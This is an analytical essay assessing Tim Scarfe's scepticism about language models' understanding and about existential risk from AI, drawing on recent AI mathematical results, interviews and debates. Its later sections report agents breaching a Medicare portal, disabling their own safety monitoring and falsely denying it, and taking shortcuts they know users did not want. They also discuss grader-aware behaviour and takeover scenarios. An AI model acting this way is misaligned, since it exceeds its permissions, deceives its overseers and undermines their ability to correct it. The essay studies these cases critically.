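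In August Anthropic released a paper about these zeros that lists its model as the author, Claude (2026). A note on the first page credits the model with the argument and its verification, and Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, called the result significant progress on a related problem. An AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros, followed in October. Human experts have worked through the proof, and a mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) called its implications "staggering".

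OpenAI released 377 results the same month. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that most of them came from a single prompt. The month before, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). That announcement set off a dispute over credit.

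The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is the most useful case for judging Scarfe's view, because the mathematician involved described how it came about. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove an analogous statement about curves over finite fields. That method relies on polynomials that equal zero at a point many times over, and "many times over" has no obvious meaning for the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to imitate it using a long chain of theta lifts, an existing tool for carrying information between different families of symmetries.

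*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might fit together, and that Claude made its crucial suggestion late. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. The result is about 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean. There is no paper, and Alpöge chose not to publish a prose draft that had passed 250,000 pages.

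Lean checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Within a day of the announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library had declared "full confidence" in the proof, and several independently written checkers had also accepted it. These checks came after the proof was finished, so they don't settle whether Claude also used Lean while working on it, for instance to repair steps that the checker had rejected. If it did, the proof is partly a success for LLM-Modulo, which Budd and Scarfe would have expected to do well. But Lean provides less guidance than AlphaEvolve's test, which scores each program and so steers the search toward better ones. Lean can reject a bad step, but it can't produce the idea of using theta lifts in place of Stepanov's polynomials, which had to come from Claude or Alpöge.

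### Two readings of the Riemann proof

A sceptic would first point to Alpöge's role. Budd and Scarfe describe a "supervisor illusion", in which an expert steers a model with precise prompts, throws out its bad answers and then credits the model with the result. Alpöge is an expert who had been drawn to this problem since he was a student, and he chose the approach. The ingredients came from existing mathematics; one number theorist quoted in Torres said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof is also so long and unexplained that it resembles the second skull, correct on the surface but tangled underneath. Budd and Scarfe had also predicted that mathematicians and AI systems working together might soon prove theorems that neither could prove alone.

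I think the case on the other side is stronger. The supervisor illusion requires a supervisor who supplies the understanding, but Alpöge writes that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, and nobody can currently explain it from end to end. He can't have supplied all of its coherence, though he may have supplied the direction. The idea he credits to Claude also looks very like what Budd and Scarfe ask for. It extends a method with a known history to a setting where the method's central notion had stopped making sense, and they reserve that kind of extension for the deepest level of understanding.

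Some caution about the credit is reasonable, since Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude and announced the proof the day after its stock-market debut. He rejects the cynical reading of the timing. Harrison Dupré quotes him as saying that what he saw "so amazed me" that he believes it is the dawn of something far greater. OpenAI's single-prompt results are useful here because they don't depend on anyone's account of a long collaboration. Someone still had to choose the problems, but a single prompt leaves little room for an expert to steer the model.

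Another sceptical reply is that the famous problems AI has solved happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks the Riemann hypothesis rules this out, because people had named it in advance as the problem to watch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that only a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. This answers the worry about choosing examples after the fact. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, so the proof doesn't show that the same methods would work where nobody can check the answer.

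So LLMs can produce new knowledge, at least in mathematics, and Buzzard's remark no longer describes them. The proof alone doesn't show whether Claude understands it, and asking Claude for an explanation wouldn't be enough. Torres cites research by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof it accompanied. A fluent account of a proof can therefore differ from the proof that the computer checked.

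A better test would be to ask Claude for something that requires knowing why the argument works. Alpöge expects mathematicians to be able to simplify the proof massively, and Claude could try to do so before they do. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. If Claude could say which steps would still work for the broader families, which would fail and what might replace the ones that fail, it would be extending an idea in Scarfe's sense.

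## From doubts about ability to doubts about existential risk

Scarfe's low estimate of what language models can do is one reason he doubts that AI will soon threaten human survival. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. None of his main statements lays out the argument in steps, but together they suggest this one:

1. An AI catastrophe of the feared kind needs a system that pursues goals by making plans, including in unfamiliar situations.
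2. Current models have no goals of their own, plan poorly and understand little.
3. Nobody has shown a credible path from these models to such a system.
4. So existential risk from AI in the near term is speculative.

Scarfe makes most of the claims about current models himself. He wrote in his agency essay that language models have no agency, and he and Budd argued in 2026 that the models' understanding is shallow. The doubts about planning come more from Kambhampati. The complaint about the missing path and the conclusion come from the notes to Scarfe's 2023 commentary with David Foster, so Foster shares them. The opening premise is a reconstruction. Scarfe wrote that arguments for existential risk depend on goals, but he was describing other people's arguments, which doesn't commit him to the view that no catastrophe could happen without goals.

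### Goals as a useful fiction

In the agency essay, Scarfe treats a language model as an extension of the person using it, who supplies the purpose and decides what the output means. He then questions whether anything has goals in the way people assume. Even infants see other people's actions as aimed at something, but a goal may be only a convenient description. One of his examples is that unrelated crustaceans have evolved a crab-like body several times, which looks planned although evolution has no plan. He suggests that human behaviour might not be fundamentally different.

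Scarfe disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for AI risk, which relies on two ideas. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, however trivial or harmful. According to instrumental convergence, systems with very different goals would have reason to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. A machine built only to make paper clips might therefore harm people who stood in its way. Scarfe objects that intelligence and goals emerge together from complicated physical processes, so nobody can just attach an arbitrary goal to an intelligent machine. He also thinks a dangerous system is a distant prospect, because simulating those processes would take enormous amounts of computation.

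The essay draws on a discussion with Connor Leahy in which this view of goals was used to challenge the existential-risk argument. Someone with Leahy's worries could answer that a useful fiction can still help us make good predictions. If you expect a chess engine to play as though it wants to win, you will predict its moves well and probably still lose. Scarfe accepts something close to this. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Agency and Energy Based Models* (2026), an interview with the researcher Jeff Beck, he suggested that no agent can really cause its own actions, but that with enough planning it is "as if" it did. On that view, the fiction also applies to people, who can be dangerous all the same.

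In the January 2026 essay, Budd and Scarfe instead argue that agency requires intelligence, because purposeful behaviour needs some ability to model the world and respond to it. But they think a machine can be intelligent without having agency. The two evolved together in animals, while an AI system could have knowledge and reasoning without any control over its future. This helps the sceptic because it means a very capable system isn't automatically dangerous.

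It also weakens Scarfe's earlier objection to Bostrom. If engineers can separate intelligence from goals, it is less clear why they couldn't combine intelligence with bad goals. Engineers also choose whether to keep the two apart, and companies already sell agents, LLMs that can use tools and act over many steps with little supervision. Yoshua Bengio's proposal for AI without agency relies on the same separation, but he offers it as a safeguard rather than a reason to worry less.

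### The burden of proof

The 2023 commentary on the Munk debate is mostly about missing evidence. According to the notes from Machine Learning Street Talk, Max Tegmark argued that AI has an unparalleled "blast radius" that could include human extinction. Scarfe and Foster replied that he gave no credible mechanism. They also rejected what they took to be Bengio's claim that machines would necessarily develop a desire for self-preservation, because they saw no sign of this in existing systems. They wanted LeCun to say much more about what current systems couldn't do and why nobody needed to fear superintelligence soon. They preferred Mitchell's position that nothing in existing AI supports scenarios of malevolent or misguided superintelligence.

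The motion was about AI research and development, which includes what researchers might build later, but they applied a narrower standard, concluding in the notes that no speaker made a credible case that "today's AI" poses an existential threat. Tegmark and Bengio could have agreed with that and still won the debate. Even according to the notes, the question is how and when machines will eventually surpass human intelligence, not whether they will. So the disagreement was largely about timing, and about how much evidence people should want before they act.

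Scarfe's show, Machine Learning Street Talk, returned to that issue a year later in *How seriously should we take AI X-risk?* (2024), an interview with Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton. According to the episode's description, by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act, but governments also have to set priorities and don't spend much time on alien invasions, for example.

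Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan had just argued, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that nobody has a sound way to estimate the danger. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no established theory for calculating its probability, and experts' guesses differ enormously. This is Kapoor's argument rather than Scarfe's, though it fits the complaint about speculation. Without a sound estimate, nobody can say that the risk is negligible either, and Kapoor and Narayanan recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

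### Whether a catastrophe needs a planner

Scarfe is right that prominent arguments for existential risk depend on goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, focuses on systems that combine advanced abilities with planning and an awareness of how power works. But a person can supply the planning. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a scenario-planning post from the research group Convergence, distinguishes the risks of misuse, accidents and changes in the structure of society from the risk posed by AI agents. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals, and the people who built it chose the target and worked out the plan.

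Beck told Scarfe that he worries much more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. His example was somebody building a virus that takes down the internet. He also allowed that a disaster could happen without anyone intending it, if someone told a powerful system to end world hunger and it did so by killing everyone. Beck would blame the person who specified the goal so naively, though the harm would be the same whoever was at fault.

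Harm may not require human-like reasoning either. In May 2026, Scarfe interviewed Beth Barnes and David Rein of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The Transcript Desk published an edited transcript as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. In it, Scarfe worries that a model might give the right answer while doing something nonsensical in the background. Rein agreed that this matters for how well a model copes with new situations, but he doubted that a model has to reason as humans do to have a significant impact. Barnes said that METR is less concerned with whether a model works "the right way" than with predicting its effects on the world.

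A sceptic can reply that most misuse and accidents would fall far short of extinction. Killing or permanently disempowering everyone is very hard while people are fighting back, and a system that can't adapt its plans would probably fail. That is a good reason to expect smaller disasters rather than the largest ones, but it is less reassuring if a capable group adapts the plans and uses AI for the technical work. The premise therefore seems right about AI taking over by itself, but wrong about AI catastrophes in general.

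### What misbehaving agents reveal about goals

The newest models plan far better than the ones Scarfe first judged, and AI has produced new mathematics. His claim that models have no goals of their own has held up better than the rest of his description. OpenAI's published reports of misbehaving agents are the most relevant recent evidence.

OpenAI had published 19 such cases by 16 October 2026, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

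Two later cases concern control more directly. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases show that agents can act competently against real systems, over a series of steps, in ways their developer didn't want, but they don't show that the agents had aims beyond the task. An agent that breaks into a portal to finish an assignment has a goal in the "as if" sense, but the goal comes from the assignment. The false denial is harder to interpret. It could be an attempt to avoid correction, or an inaccurate report by a model that describes its own behaviour poorly.

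A separate attack by an AI agent on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has divided people along the same lines. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, includes a section on how the attack demonstrates "real-world loss of control". In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that people who speculate about superintelligence need to know what psychologists and biologists have learned about goals, or they will project their own evolved motives onto machines. Evolved creatures keep their goals in every setting and resist interference, but Boudry sees no evidence that the agent resisted shutdown, and the attack ended when the company's security team intervened.

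Boudry's reply is strong against the claim that today's agents already want to survive. It is much weaker as a defence of the whole argument, because the Medicare agent did its damage without any such desire. An agent can also stop when somebody intervenes only because it has no means of carrying on, so its stopping is little evidence of what a more capable agent would do if stopping meant failing at its task.

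The misbehaviour isn't only a result of poor understanding. Poor understanding does explain an older experiment that Barnes and Rein described, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting coins instead of finishing the race, because it had no concept of a race. But Rein says that current models can recognise, when asked in conversation, that a particular shortcut isn't what the user wanted, and yet they take it when doing the task. Kambhampati's warning about written reasoning applies here too, because a sensible answer in a chat may have little to do with the process that controls an agent's actions. If so, developers can't make an agent safe just by checking that it gives the right answers about safety.

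### Forecasts of a path

Kokotajlo's team has at least described a path from current models to catastrophe. In its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), AI systems take over AI research and improve so quickly that their developers lose control. Whether the path is credible depends partly on how soon AI could do that research. Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his 2026 interview.

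Other informed people expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation, but he also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. These aren't estimates of the chance of extinction, which would also depend on what the systems did and whether people could stop them. But a one-in-five chance of such rapid change, from someone on the slower side of the debate, makes near-term risk hard to dismiss.

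Much of the argument for short timelines relies on METR's measurements. METR times skilled people on tasks that take from a few seconds to about 15 hours, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Using human time lets METR compare very different models, from GPT-2 onwards, on one scale. Scarfe told Barnes and Rein that Kokotajlo considers this work probably the most important single piece of evidence on AI timelines.

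The measurements have weaknesses, some of which Rein pointed out himself. METR had human completion times for only about two-thirds of the tasks and estimated the rest. Rein also said that the tasks resemble the models' training data more closely than a random sample of economically important work would. A sceptic can fairly add that a rising trend doesn't explain what is causing it. Scarfe gave sceptics plenty of time too. In August 2026, for example, Machine Learning Street Talk released an interview with Adam Becker called *Every Exponential Ends*.

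But Scarfe's favourite example also counts against him. He told Barnes and Rein that LLMs' scores collapsed when the second version of ARC-AGI came out, but that the models had mastered it eight months later. He takes this to show that models learn patterns from many examples and collapse when the task changes. Barnes argued instead that people build such benchmarks by looking for easy tasks that current models happen to fail, so she would expect rapid improvement afterwards. On either explanation, the failures didn't last. Kokotajlo likewise thinks that predictions that deep learning is about to hit a wall have a terrible record.

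Nobody has proved that this path leads to catastrophe, but the path now seems credible. The sceptic's best remaining reply is that automating research on computers, where machines can check much of the work, is very different from acquiring power in a world full of people and institutions. Kokotajlo doesn't answer this objection in his forecast.

### The harms Scarfe stresses

Scarfe does take some harms from AI seriously, mostly harms to people who rely on it. In the agency essay, he argues that experts can use a language model well because they know enough to filter what it writes, but beginners often can't tell when it is wrong. He compares heavy reliance on a model to change blindness, in which someone concentrating on one part of a scene misses a large change elsewhere. He also thinks people develop ideas and exercise their agency by working directly with the material, for example when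 they write and edit, so they give up some of that agency when they hand the work to a model.

By 2026 he was asking about similar problems in organisations. When he interviewed Thomas Ahle of Normal Computing, a company that had built a 580,000-line chip-design simulator with AI in 43 days, he repeatedly asked him how anyone could know that such work was correct. The episode notes from Machine Learning Street Talk use the phrase "understanding debt" for what a team takes on when nobody reads the code. He also asked Beck about enfeeblement, loss of control and AI "making us dumb", though he presented these as common worries. Beck feared a future in which people only approve or reject what machines produce, but he expected people to adapt, as they did when tractors replaced most farm labour.

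These worries are closer to existential risk than Scarfe's criticism of Bostrom might suggest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems replace them, without any system seizing power. Over-reliance and understanding debt would make that process harder to reverse. A sceptic can say that this is speculative too, and that people usually notice when a technology serves them badly. But this path to disaster doesn't require an AI with goals, and Scarfe already accepts its first steps.

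### Sceptics who disagree about the danger

Keith Duggar, Scarfe's co-interviewer, also doubts what LLMs can do, on computational grounds. Scarfe told Beck that Duggar ranks agents by the kind of computing they perform. In his ranking, a machine with a fixed number of internal states is a weak agent, and a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory, is a strong one. In October 2024 Duggar debated Liron Shapira on Doom Debates. They argued at length about whether LLMs fall short of Turing machines, but they also had to discuss orthogonality, instrumental convergence and whether intelligence is enough to take over the world. A limit on today's LLMs does not settle those questions, because developers can connect a model to external memory or replace it with a different kind of system.

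Duggar has also been sceptical about policy. In May 2026 he spent about 80 minutes pushing back against Brad Carson, a former US congressman who campaigns for AI regulation. Carson argues that, just as scientists halted recombinant DNA research in 1975, governments can still restrain AI, partly because the West controls the chips it runs on.

Gary Marcus is at least as critical of LLMs as Scarfe, but he has drawn very different conclusions about policy. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he told a US Senate committee that the country needed an agency to oversee AI. His essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) reconciles these positions by arguing that a mediocre system that is unreliable and widely used can do great harm long before anyone builds a superintelligence. On this view, bad reasoning is one of the dangers. Marcus regards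 human extinction as unlikely, so he doesn't fully agree with Shapira either.

Melanie Mitchell shares many of Marcus's doubts about LLMs and argued against the motion in Toronto. But in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, she worries that people will give AI systems too much autonomy without fully understanding their limitations. She and Marcus mainly differ over how alarmed to be and what governments should do, and a better test of reasoning wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

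Scarfe's concern with how a model reaches its answers can also strengthen the case for worry. In July 2026 he interviewed researchers from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden goals, about a method for measuring whether a model behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it. The episode, made in partnership with Apollo, opened with the question of whether an AI can do the right thing for the wrong reason. The results for OpenAI's o3 came from an intermediate version without safety training, so they are weak evidence about the released model. But the problem isn't limited to o3. Barnes had told Scarfe in May that a model which does what people want can look exactly like one that is cooperating only until it has more power. Scarfe has long argued that a right answer doesn't prove that a model reasoned, and the same argument applies to treating good behaviour in a test as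 proof of safety.
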